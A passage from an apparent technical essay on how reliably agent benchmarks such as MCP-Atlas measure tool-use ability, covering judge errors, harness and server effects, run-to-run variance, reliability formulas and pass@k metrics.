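| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

This is the best available estimate of how often MCP-Atlas's verdicts are wrong, but it isn't precise. If the 89 tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 22%, but Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain how they chose the tasks. They also used one agent per benchmark. Another agent might write answers that are easier or harder to mark, so the table is weak evidence that MCP-Atlas's verdicts are more accurate than BFCL's or less accurate than τ²-Bench's.

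The effect of these errors on the pass rate depends on their direction as well as their number. In τ²-Bench, eight of the 11 wrong verdicts were wrongful fails and three were wrongful passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues give no such split for MCP-Atlas. If all 12 errors there were wrongful fails, the agent's pass rate on those tasks should have been 13.5 points higher. If all were wrongful passes, it should have been 13.5 points lower. If there were six of each, they cancelled out and the pass rate was correct.

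The count of 12 errors also doesn't distinguish faulty claim lists from mistakes by the judge, and some errors may be due to neither. In the task about website components, for example, an expert might accept the version number alone, which fails the rubric even if every claim in the rubric is true and the judge marks each one correctly.

The audit itself should also be treated with some caution. The paper proposes a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which relies mainly on state checks, and compares Tool-Veritas's 95.5% agreement with experts to 87% for MCP-Atlas. It acknowledges that the tasks and agents differ, so the comparison isn't controlled. The paper also presents the flight example as a retail case, although the customer is cancelling reservations. The mislabelled example doesn't invalidate 496 expert reviews, but it makes the planned release of the underlying records more important.

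### From wrong marks to a wrong pass rate

Two rates determine what marking errors do to a score. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that pass, and specificity is the share of bad answers that fail. If a share p of an agent's answers are truly good, then

observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. An agent that truly succeeds on 80% of tasks then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and one that succeeds on 60% scores 58%. The 20-point gap shrinks to 16 because the errors multiply every difference between agents by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. The order stays the same, so errors of this kind harm a ranking less than they harm the scores.

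The order can change if the error rates differ between agents. For example, a judge might pass 95% of agent A's good answers because they are tidy and easy to follow, but only 88% of agent B's because B buries facts in long paragraphs. If the judge also passes 10% of each agent's bad answers, and A truly succeeds on 70% of tasks and B on 74%, then A scores 69.5% and B scores 67.7%. B ranks second because of how it writes, even though it is better at using tools.

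You can calculate the true success rate from the pass rate if you know the sensitivity and specificity. If both were 90%, Muse Spark's 82.2% pass rate would mean that about 90% of its answers were good. If sensitivity were 95% and specificity 80%, about 83% would be good. Nobody has published these rates for MCP-Atlas, and both of these guesses imply fewer errors than the experts found.

Within a task, the effect of a wrong mark depends on the number of claims. The table's middle column assumes a perfect answer and a judge that gives no half marks and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each claim. The last column assumes a flawless judge and one false claim that no correct answer can satisfy.

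| Claims in the task | Perfect answer passes despite judge errors | What an answer needs if one claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | It can't pass |
| 3 | 73% | It can't pass |
| 4 | 95% | All three other claims |
| 5 | 92% | All four other claims |
| 6 | 89% | 4.5 marks from the five other claims |

Both faults matter less on longer lists, because an answer with four or more claims can lose a whole mark and still pass. The same judge wrongly fails 8% of perfect answers on five-claim tasks but 19% on two-claim tasks. A longer list helps much less when errors come in groups. For example, a judge that overlooks one paragraph may reject every claim that depends on it.

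Marking errors also let some bad answers pass. An answer that gets three of five claims right should fail, but it passes about 14% of the time if the judge mismarks 10% of correct claims and 10% of incorrect ones. These errors matter most for answers near the threshold, where one wrong mark can change the verdict.

### Do the errors multiply?

Caban proposes a simple rule for combining faults from different stages of an evaluation:

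V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ is how well simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is how well the marking agrees with an independent standard. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, respectively, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban calls this a heuristic, not a proved theorem, and it assumes the stages fail independently.

The rule doesn't hold for plain accuracy, even when that assumption is true. Suppose a faulty claim list would reverse the correct verdict on 10% of tasks, and the judge independently reverses 10% of the resulting verdicts. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. But the final verdict is also right when both errors occur, because they cancel out. For example, the list might require a false date and a lenient judge might accept the true one. That adds 1%, so accuracy is 82%, above the supposed maximum. With error rates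 of 30% and 40%, the product is 42% and the actual accuracy is 54%.

The rule does work for sensitivity + specificity − 1, the factor by which gaps between agents shrink. In the first example, this factor is 0.8 for each stage and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for both, so a true 20-point gap would appear as about 13 points. Caban is right that moderate faults can combine into a serious one, provided they are measured in quantities that can be multiplied. Caban's three quantities can't be multiplied this way. V₃ is a kappa or a similar coefficient, and the same judge can have a kappa of 0.80 on one set of claims and 0.43 on another.

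The rule's inputs are also rough estimates. Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks, based on the empty agent's 38% pass rate on the airline tasks. The empty agent's pass rate on the retail tasks is 6%, which would make V₁ 0.94. Caban doesn't calculate a total for any benchmark in the comparison, because none has a suitable published measure of V₃.

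## How far do testing conditions move the score?

Even with perfect marking, the same model can get different pass rates on the same tasks under different harnesses. The harness gives the model the request and the tool descriptions, carries out its calls, returns the results and controls when the run ends. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. If a test is supposed to measure the model, a difference like this is construct-irrelevant variance.

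### What the harness decides

A turn limit caps how many times the model can respond, while a call limit caps how many tool calls it can make. The difference matters because some models request several calls in one turn. Under a 20-turn limit, a model that makes one call per turn gets about 20 calls, but a model that makes five per turn gets about 100.

When a server times out or refuses a call, the harness can repeat the call itself, report the error to the model or end the task. The revised MCP-Atlas (Bandi et al.) allows up to five retries per task and gives the model a summary of the errors.

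Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Bandi and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 at "max", GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", and o3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 at their defaults. The labels come from different companies, so nobody can say whether "max" and "xhigh" are equivalent. The two lowest-ranked models both ran at their defaults, but so did GLM-5.1, which came fifth.

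A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Scale AI adds no system prompt that would shape the model's behaviour, although a company using the model would probably write one.

The tool-calling interface sets the format in which a model receives tool descriptions and returns its calls. A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can greatly lower the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) proposes measuring the performance lost to the call format separately from the performance gained by running the tool, which would help show when a low score is due to the format.

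### The April 2026 re-scoring

In April 2026, Scale AI made three changes to MCP-Atlas at once. It upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls per task. Scale AI meant the new limit to treat models alike whether they make calls one at a time or in parallel. Eight models appear in both the December 2025 ranking by Bandi and colleagues and the re-scored ranking. The table also shows mean coverage where both versions report it.

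| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Change (points) | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 | 78.5% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 67.6% | +7.0 | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 62.0% | +4.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.5% | 50.1% | +5.6 | 64.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 | 62.2% | 69.7% |
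| o3 Pro | 43.6% | 44.5% | +0.9 | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.6% | 40.2% | +5.6 | – | – |

All eight pass rates rose, by 7.9 points on average, but the gains were very uneven. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 8.2 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro to half a point behind, effectively a tie. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 Pro had been within a point of one another but were later spread over 15 points. Someone using this benchmark to choose among those three would have had almost no reason to prefer Sonnet in December but a strong reason in April.

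No single change can explain these results. Bandi and colleagues compared three newer judges and found that their scores differed by at most 4.6 points on any agent. That is far less than Gemini 3 Pro's gain, but they didn't include the old judge in the comparison. More calls and retries can't help a model on tasks where it never calls a tool, which was often the case for o3 Pro. The reasoning settings may also have changed. The December list labels o3 Pro "high", while the revised paper lists it at its default, and Sonnet 4.5 has a "thinking" label only in the later ranking.

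The coverage figures suggest that extra calls and retries do not fully explain the change in pass rates. More calls and retries should normally raise both coverage and the pass rate, but coverage fell for four of the six models with both figures. A judge that gave fewer half marks could produce this pattern. For example, it might raise one four-claim answer from 0.625 to 0.75 and lower another from 0.375 to 0, which would add a pass but reduce average coverage. Scale AI could test this by having the new judge mark the December answers, if it still has them. The test would take about 4,700 judgments per model and no new agent runs.

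The leaderboard page also mixes old and new text. It lists the top pass rate as 83.6% in the header, 62.3% in the findings, 82.2% in a table and 88.1% in the main ranking. The 62.3% and the failure percentages predate the revision, despite a note near the top that all scores use the new method. The date at the bottom is 8 April 2026, but the ranking includes later models such as GPT-5.6. The main ranking is the safest part to quote, along with the access date.

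### Swapping only the harness

A harness can hide every difference between models if it does the difficult work for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, in which an agent uses three MCP tools to collect trade records from a mock service that injects faults and duplicates. In the original harness, fixed code retried failed calls, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the data. On one task, seven models submitted identical data in all five runs and scored a perfect 1.000 against the true records.

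When Zhang and colleagues left those decisions to the models, four models still scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400 and the other two scored zero. Some low scores reflected the added work of writing out the records. In the wider set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B could fetch about 83% of the records when the harness handled the paging, but it submitted nothing when it had to write out the full set itself. Removing help from a harness can therefore add irrelevant difficulty as well as expose real differences between models.

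Harnesses that leave such decisions to the model seem to affect the score much less. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated some runs with nothing changed. On their larger set of up to 445 coding tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run unchanged.

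However, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A harness that suits one model can therefore be a poor choice for another. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) similarly found that, in a benchmark of reusing neuroscience data, changing the harness lowered a GPT model's score but had no significant effect on a Claude Opus model.

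Two of Liu and Han's tests are a little closer to MCP-Atlas because they involve spreadsheets and data analysis. Across the three harnesses, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 87.0% and 88.8% on the spreadsheet test and between 71.3% and 76.0% on the data analysis test. Repeated runs of the data analysis test in the same harness differed by as much as 4 points, so these results give little sign of a harness effect.

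*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the harness had a small effect on outcomes when it ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses. The harness had a larger effect on token use, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. Thirteen attempts failed because two of the harnesses gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used, so those failures don't measure coding ability.

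Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order on τ-bench, where the harness explained 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267, which is only four of 15 tasks. They ran each combination once and warn that chance could produce a spread of about that size. The larger coding experiments are better evidence, although they test a different kind of work. Researchers disagree about whether harness effects shrink as models improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a ten-model comparison in which the effects shrank on repairs to existing code but grew on more open-ended work.

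Experiments on the interface are also hard to interpret because agents don't always use the tools they are assigned. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with ordinary command-line tools on one software task, and only six of 21 runs with MCP tools attached used them exclusively. MCP-Atlas includes servers that run commands or code, so an agent may sometimes be able to avoid a tool it handles badly.

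### Prompts, descriptions and surplus tools

One sentence in the system prompt can have a larger effect than most harness swaps. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) used 500 paired queries to test how models respond when they have a related tool they don't need. In 1,056 cases, a model answered a question without the tool but failed to answer once the tool was available. An earlier successful tool call in the same conversation recovered 410 of those answers but lost 232 others. One sentence about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points, but it also led models to skip the tool in some cases where they needed it.

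MCP-Atlas tasks always require tools, but some models don't call any. An instruction to check the available tools before answering might help those models a great deal and the others hardly at all. Scale AI hasn't published a test of this. A large gain would suggest that a low score partly reflects a model's default behavior, which its developer could easily correct.

Tool descriptions can also affect results. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) argues that a model's choice of tool depends on how accurately the description conveys what the tool does. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with two tools that took identical inputs, in which editing only the descriptions changed which tool models chose. This matters for MCP-Atlas because many of its distractors resemble the tools a task requires.

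The number of tools offered may also affect the score. *ComplexMCP* (2026) tested four models with distractor tools, ranging from none to its full set, and several models succeeded less often as distractors were added. But in *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a computer-use benchmark, models were sometimes more accurate with tools available even on tasks where none of the tools was useful, apparently because the tools helped them rule out wrong approaches.

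All models in MCP-Atlas work from the same tool descriptions, so a misleading description may make a task harder for all of them. It distorts the ranking only if it misleads some models more than others. Rewording the descriptions on a few hundred tasks would show whether that happens.

### Servers that change between runs

Bandi and colleagues fix the software version of each MCP server and restart the servers for every run. They also load fixed data into servers that store files or records, so the campaign data in the advertising task should stay the same. But many servers fetch data from outside services that Scale AI doesn't control. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change if those services change their interfaces, go offline or limit how many requests they accept.

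The paper doesn't report how much server outages affect the score, but the server counts allow a rough estimate. If Oxylabs, which 155 of the 1,000 tasks require, went offline for a tenth of one model's run, the outage would affect about 16 tasks and could lower the model's score by up to 1.6 points. An outage lasting the whole run could lower it by 15.5 points, although agents would probably find some of the information through another server.

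Rate limits could also affect models unequally. A full run took between 2 and 18 hours, depending on the model. If the fastest and slowest models made the same number of calls, the fastest would send them nine times as quickly and be more likely to reach a limit. Retries help only if the service accepts requests again before the retries run out.

Drift matters most when models are tested months apart. The older models' scores on the leaderboard match those in the revised paper, so Scale AI apparently didn't rerun them when it added newer ones. It could check for drift by rerunning one old, fixed model alongside each new one. If the old model's score drops by much more than it normally varies between runs, the services or other testing conditions have probably changed.

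### Which difficulties belong in the test?

Zhang and colleagues usefully propose that benchmark makers list the decisions their construct includes. If the harness doesn't leave all of them to the model, the makers should change the harness or present the score as the performance of the whole system.

Scale AI says MCP-Atlas measures how well models recover from errors, so a real error can be part of the construct. In the January version, financial servers had error rates of up to 45%, often because agents used the wrong date format or didn't specify the right stock symbol. Agents recovered from about 60% of errors on average. An agent that reads the error message and corrects the date shows tool-use competency. If the harness corrected those dates automatically, the score would no longer reflect that skill.

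An outage during only one model's run can make the comparison unfair, because that agent may have no way to get the facts even if it responds sensibly. Having the harness retry failed calls makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes a chance for the agent to decide whether to wait, try again or use another tool. That loss matters if the benchmark counts handling temporary server failures as part of "recovering from errors."

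A benchmark can avoid this trade-off by creating the same errors for every model, as ComtradeBench does. But a decision can distinguish models only if they make it differently. Zhang and colleagues let models choose whether to retry or skip after a fault, and none chose to skip in 120 attempts.

Evaluators also need to decide whether the effects of call limits and reasoning effort are relevant to the competency they want to measure. A tight limit on tool calls is relevant if competency includes using few calls, but otherwise it penalizes thorough searches. More reasoning may improve tool use, so its effect may be relevant, but the score then applies only to the model at that reasoning setting.

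### A product is always a model plus a harness

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used almost 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks to estimate how consistently each benchmark would rank fixed combinations of model and harness, and how consistently it would rank the models themselves if the harness could change. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for combinations but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Some developers would object that there is no reason to separate the two, because nobody uses a model without a harness. That is a good defence of a score for a particular combination, but the score is a less reliable guide to how the models themselves rank.

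More tasks would not solve the problem. Let M be the variance between models that persists across harnesses, and let H be the variance due to some models suiting particular harnesses better. With unlimited tasks and h harnesses, the highest possible reliability for ranking models is

M / (M + H/h)

For example, if M is 3 and H is 1, the maximum is 0.75 with one harness and 0.90 with three. Hardy and colleagues found that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks had only two harnesses, so the individual estimates are very uncertain. MCP-Atlas was not among the nine, and nobody can estimate H for it because it has only one harness.

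The objection therefore supports a statement such as "Claude Opus 4.5 passes 69.8% of these tasks in Scale AI's harness at high reasoning effort", but not a claim about the model's competency regardless of harness. It also doesn't show how a commercial product would perform, because Bandi and colleagues built their lightweight client "to isolate model capabilities", and a company would normally use a different client.

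## How much of a pass rate is luck in the tasks and runs?

If Scale AI reran MCP-Atlas with the same model, harness and judge, the pass rate would change a little, because an agent doesn't behave identically each time. It would probably change more if Scale AI also replaced the 1,000 tasks with another 1,000 of the same kind, since some would suit the model better and others worse. Task-specific luck is the part of a score that wouldn't repeat with a new run and new tasks.

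Luck can greatly change a model's score on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A pass rate averages over many tasks, which cancels out most of this luck, but the rest may still be large compared with the gap between two models.

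### Four sources of variation

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others set out in 1972, splits the variance of scores into components. If each result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, results on a benchmark vary for four reasons:

- Some models do better than others across all tasks: σ²(m).
- Some tasks are harder for every model: σ²(t).
- Some models do better or worse on a particular task than their general level and the task's difficulty would predict: σ²(mt).
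- The same model gets different results on the same task in different runs: σ²(e).

With n(t) tasks and n(r) runs of each task, the reliability of a ranking is

σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt)/n(t) + σ²(e)/(n(t)n(r))]

Task difficulty doesn't appear in this formula because a hard task lowers every model's score. Hardy and colleagues point out that difficulty cancels only if all the models take the same tasks. Difficulty also matters when someone reads a score on its own, for example as the share of look-up requests a model can handle, because another set of tasks might have been harder. The term σ²(t)/n(t) is therefore added to the denominator for an absolute score.

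In an invented example, σ²(mt) and σ²(e) are both 0.06, σ²(t) is 0.09, and each model attempts each task once.

| Standard deviation of the models' true pass rates | Ranking, 1,000 tasks | Ranking, 100 tasks | Absolute score, 1,000 tasks | Absolute score, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 2 points | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The amount of luck is the same in both rows, so reliability depends heavily on how different the models are. Both spreads are realistic. The 20 models that Bandi and colleagues tested for their May paper had a standard deviation of 11.7 points, while the top ten on Scale AI's leaderboard in late October 2026 had one of 2.1. (These are observed spreads, which include some luck, so the true ones are a little smaller.)

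New tasks reduce luck more than new runs do. If the models differ by 2 points, five runs of 100 tasks give a reliability of 0.36, while one run of 500 tasks, which is the same number of attempts, gives 0.63. Extra runs average out only σ²(e), but extra tasks also average out σ²(mt). However, adding tasks takes a lot of work, since people spent an average of 4.6 hours writing, checking and documenting each MCP-Atlas task.

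### What happened in science classrooms

Around 1990, American schools began to supplement multiple-choice tests with practical tasks, and people worried that markers would disagree about how to score them. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) found that scores depended heavily on which tasks pupils were given and hardly at all on who marked them. In the science study, pupils worked out which paper towel held the most water and which surroundings sow bugs preferred. Many pupils did well on one task but badly on another.

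This interaction between person and task accounted for 82% of the variance in that study, 49% in a mathematics study and 48% in a statewide science assessment. It was also the largest component of the variance when Navy machinists (60%) and Marine riflemen (55%) performed tasks from their jobs. To reach a reliability of 0.80, the three school tests would have needed between 8 and 23 tasks, and the two military tests would have needed 17 and 35.

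By the same calculation, the invented benchmark needs 34 tasks if the models differ by 12 points and 1,200 if they differ by 2. MCP-Atlas has far more tasks than any classroom test, but its users often want to tell apart models that are much more alike than those pupils were.

Shavelson and colleagues also had 26 pupils do two tasks in both May and October. The combination of pupil and task accounted for 32% of the variance, and the combination of pupil, task and occasion accounted for 59%. For example, the same pupil might do better with paper towels in May and with bugs in October. When pupils do each task only once, researchers can't tell whether a poor result reflects the task or the day, so a follow-up, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, revisited the 1993 interpretation.

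MCP-Atlas has the same problem, because each model attempts each task once. In the invented example, an analyst could estimate the sum of σ²(mt) and σ²(e), 0.12, but not the two parts. The sum is enough to calculate the reliability of a single run, but the analyst needs each part to decide whether more runs are worthwhile. Five runs per task would cut the error variance by 40% if the parts were equal, but by 73% if σ²(mt) were 0.01 and σ²(e) were 0.11.

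### Why 36 servers may matter more than 1,000 tasks

The formula so far treats the tasks as unrelated, but many of them use the same servers. If a model handles Notion badly, it may lose marks on all 75 tasks that require Notion. Accounting for this adds σ²(ms)/n(s) to the denominator, where σ²(ms) is the model-by-server variance component and n(s) is the number of servers.

MCPMark's uneven results across servers give some idea of its size. After adjustment for each model's overall level and each server's difficulty, the remaining differences among the six highest-scoring models that Wu and colleagues tested have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Each server has only 20 to 30 tasks, so part of this variation is luck in the tasks and runs. A reasonable guess for the standard deviation of the rest is 8 points.

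If the figure were also 8 points in MCP-Atlas, the server term would be 0.0064/36 = 0.00018, compared with 0.00012 for tasks and runs together. For models that differ by 2 points, reliability would fall from 0.77 to 0.57, and unlimited tasks on the same servers would raise it only to 0.69. For models that differ by 12 points, reliability would still be 0.98. The true effect of the servers may be slightly larger because tasks use them unevenly, which makes the 36 servers equivalent in this calculation to about 31 used equally often.

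Hardy and colleagues prove a similar result for whole benchmarks. If models have strengths on particular benchmarks, spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks makes the overall ranking more reliable. They project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. In the invented example, spreading the 1,000 tasks over 100 servers would raise reliability from 0.57 to 0.68.

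Eight points may be too high for MCP-Atlas, because nearly all its tasks combine two or more servers, which would dilute the effect of a weakness on any one of them. The January results also showed the same ranking in every task group. The server term counts as luck only if the conclusion extends to other servers. A company that used exactly these 36 servers in these proportions could ignore it, but "tool-use competency" also covers servers that Scale AI didn't choose.

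Reliability coefficients can be very uncertain when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks and attributed about 59% of the random variance to the interaction between model and benchmark. Three alternative analyses, with five or six models, gave reliabilities of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, and every interval included zero. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, prefers the minimum detectable difference, which doesn't require an estimate of how much the models differ:

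minimum detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

In the invented example, this is 3.0 points with 1,000 tasks and 9.6 points with 100. Adding the server term raises the 1,000-task figure to 4.8 points.

### How much agents vary between runs

The best data on repeated runs come from coding. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings (which control how randomly a model chooses words) on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

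Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model repeat itself exactly, didn't remove the variation. It also lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then phrased its next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched the whole directory and passed.

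Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a researcher needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in pass rate, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. Those runs all use the same 500 tasks, so the researcher can't learn from them whether the difference would persist on new tasks, however many runs are added.

Their median standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a σ²(e) of about 0.11. For Devstral-2, which passed 63.5% of tasks in one harness, σ²(e) was 0.06, as in the invented example. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in reasoning tests to repeated runs, but that figure apparently covers only shifts in the score of a whole run. Changes on individual questions would be part of the quarter of the variance left unexplained.

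Not every study separates the variance between tasks from the variance between runs. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of network configuration, a median of 57% of the variance came from different versions of the same task template. Each version also had its own run, so this figure includes variance from both tasks and runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the two by giving an agent up to 64 attempts at each question. It recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of an agent's variance that comes from lasting differences between tasks. In the invented example, the intraclass correlation would be (0.09 + 0.06) / (0.09 + 0.06 + 0.06) = 0.71.

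Repeated runs can also mislead if they return stored replies instead of new ones. When Anand repeated judgments by language models, the service that relayed the requests at first returned stored copies of earlier replies 99.8% of the time, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand also audited 628 papers and found that only 17% to 20% stated whether the evaluation had more than one run.

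### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup. The pass rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The 18.9-point range overstates how much two runs typically differ, because a range tends to grow with the number of runs. Two runs picked at random would differ by about 6 points on average, which is still more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

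A standard deviation of 5.4 points is surprisingly high. If luck on each task were independent of luck on the others, the most it could be is

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points

The figure would reach 4.7 points only if the agent had the same 69.4% chance of passing every task. If the agent nearly always passed some tasks and nearly always failed others, it would be lower, for example 2.5 points with a σ²(e) of 0.06. The estimate of 5.4 has a 95% interval of roughly 4.2 to 7.6, so the excess over 4.7 could be due to chance. But even 4.2 would mean that the outcome of most tasks was close to a weighted coin toss.

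Perhaps something occasionally helped or harmed many tasks at once, such as a search tool outage. The marking criteria also change on every run, which adds noise but doesn't raise the 4.7-point ceiling unless the criteria become stricter or more lenient across a whole run. Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the complete process, so their results mix variation in the agent with variation in the marking. Marking one saved set of answers 23 times would isolate the variation in the marking.

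MCP-Atlas pass rates should vary less because the benchmark has a fixed claim list and 1,000 tasks. With that many tasks, luck that is independent from task to task would have less than a third of the effect it has with 95. More tasks wouldn't reduce the effect of an outage that hit the whole run, however, and Bandi and colleagues report no repeated runs that would reveal one.

### What the leaderboard's margins cover

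Bandi and colleagues calculate their margins of error with a bootstrap. They draw 1,000 results at random from a model's 1,000 tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculate the pass rate. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the confidence interval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pass rate is 78.2% ± 2.5 points.

Although each task has only one run, the interval includes most of the luck between runs, because each result already reflects how its run turned out. The bootstrap doesn't capture influences that many tasks share, including the choice of servers, an outage, the judge's leniency and the harness.

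These margins are also wider than necessary for comparing two models, because they include uncertainty from variation in task difficulty, even though both models faced the same tasks. A paired comparison uses only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. If model A alone passed 50 tasks and model B alone passed 30, the 2-point lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the numbers were 110 and 90, the lead would be the same size but not significant.

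The table applies this test to the top of the October leaderboard. Scale AI ranks each model at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

| Model | Pass rate | Rank under the rule | Tasks behind the leader | Lead is significant if the two models' results differ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% ± 1.95 | 1 | – | – |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.2% ± 2.05 | 1 | 9 | at most 21 tasks |
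| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% ± 2.10 | 1 | 23 | at most 137 tasks |
| Qwen3.8 | 84.5% ± 2.25 | 1 | 36 | any possible number |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% ± 2.15 | 1 | 39 | any possible number |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% ± 2.30 | 2 | 45 | any possible number |

Five models tie for first place under the rule, but Muse Spark 1.1's lead over two of them, Qwen3.8 and GLM 5.3, is significant even though the intervals overlap. Its lead over Fable 5.1 almost certainly isn't significant, since two runs of the same model would probably differ on more than 21 tasks. The difference between Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 5 may or may not be significant, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many tasks the two models differ on.

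These tests slightly favor the top-ranked model. Muse Spark 1.1 came first out of 34 models, and the top scorer in a close ranking has usually had some good luck, so its score would probably drop a little on new tasks.

### Passing once and passing every time

The usual pass rate, or pass@1, is the chance of passing a task in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent passes a task c times in n runs, that task contributes 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) to pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) to pass^k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

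Two agents with a pass@1 of 80% can be very different to work with. One might always pass the same 80% of tasks, while the other has an 80% chance of passing each task. Pass^4 is 80% for the first agent and 41% for the second. A company that runs the same kind of request every day would probably prefer the first, because it could learn which requests to avoid. MCP-Atlas can't distinguish them with one run per task.

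Wu and colleagues ran most models on MCPMark four times.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 52.6% | 68.5% | 33.9% |
| Grok 4 | 31.7% | 44.9% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.2% | 44.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 mini (medium effort) | 27.4% | 45.7% | 9.4% |
| o3 | 25.4% | 43.3% | 12.6% |

GPT-5 passed 43 of the 127 tasks in every run and failed 40 in every run. Its results on the other 44 varied, which puts the variance between runs of the same task, σ²(e), between 0.09 and 0.12. GPT-5 mini passes slightly more tasks than Grok 4 in at least one of four runs (pass@4), but Grok 4 passes almost twice as many in all four (pass^4). Whether this inconsistency is noise or part of the construct depends on whether competency includes dependability. If it does, pass^k measures something that pass@1 leaves out and that averaging over more runs would hide.

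### The public and private halves

The public and private halves of MCP-Atlas amount to a small replication. Scale AI publishes pass rates for 20 models on all 1,000 tasks and on the public 500, so the rates on the private 500 can be calculated by subtraction. Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public half, and the average gap was 5.6 points.

| Model | Public half | Private half | Gap (points) |
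|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | +9.6 |
| o3 Pro | 48.8% | 40.2% | +8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 71.2% | +8.2 |
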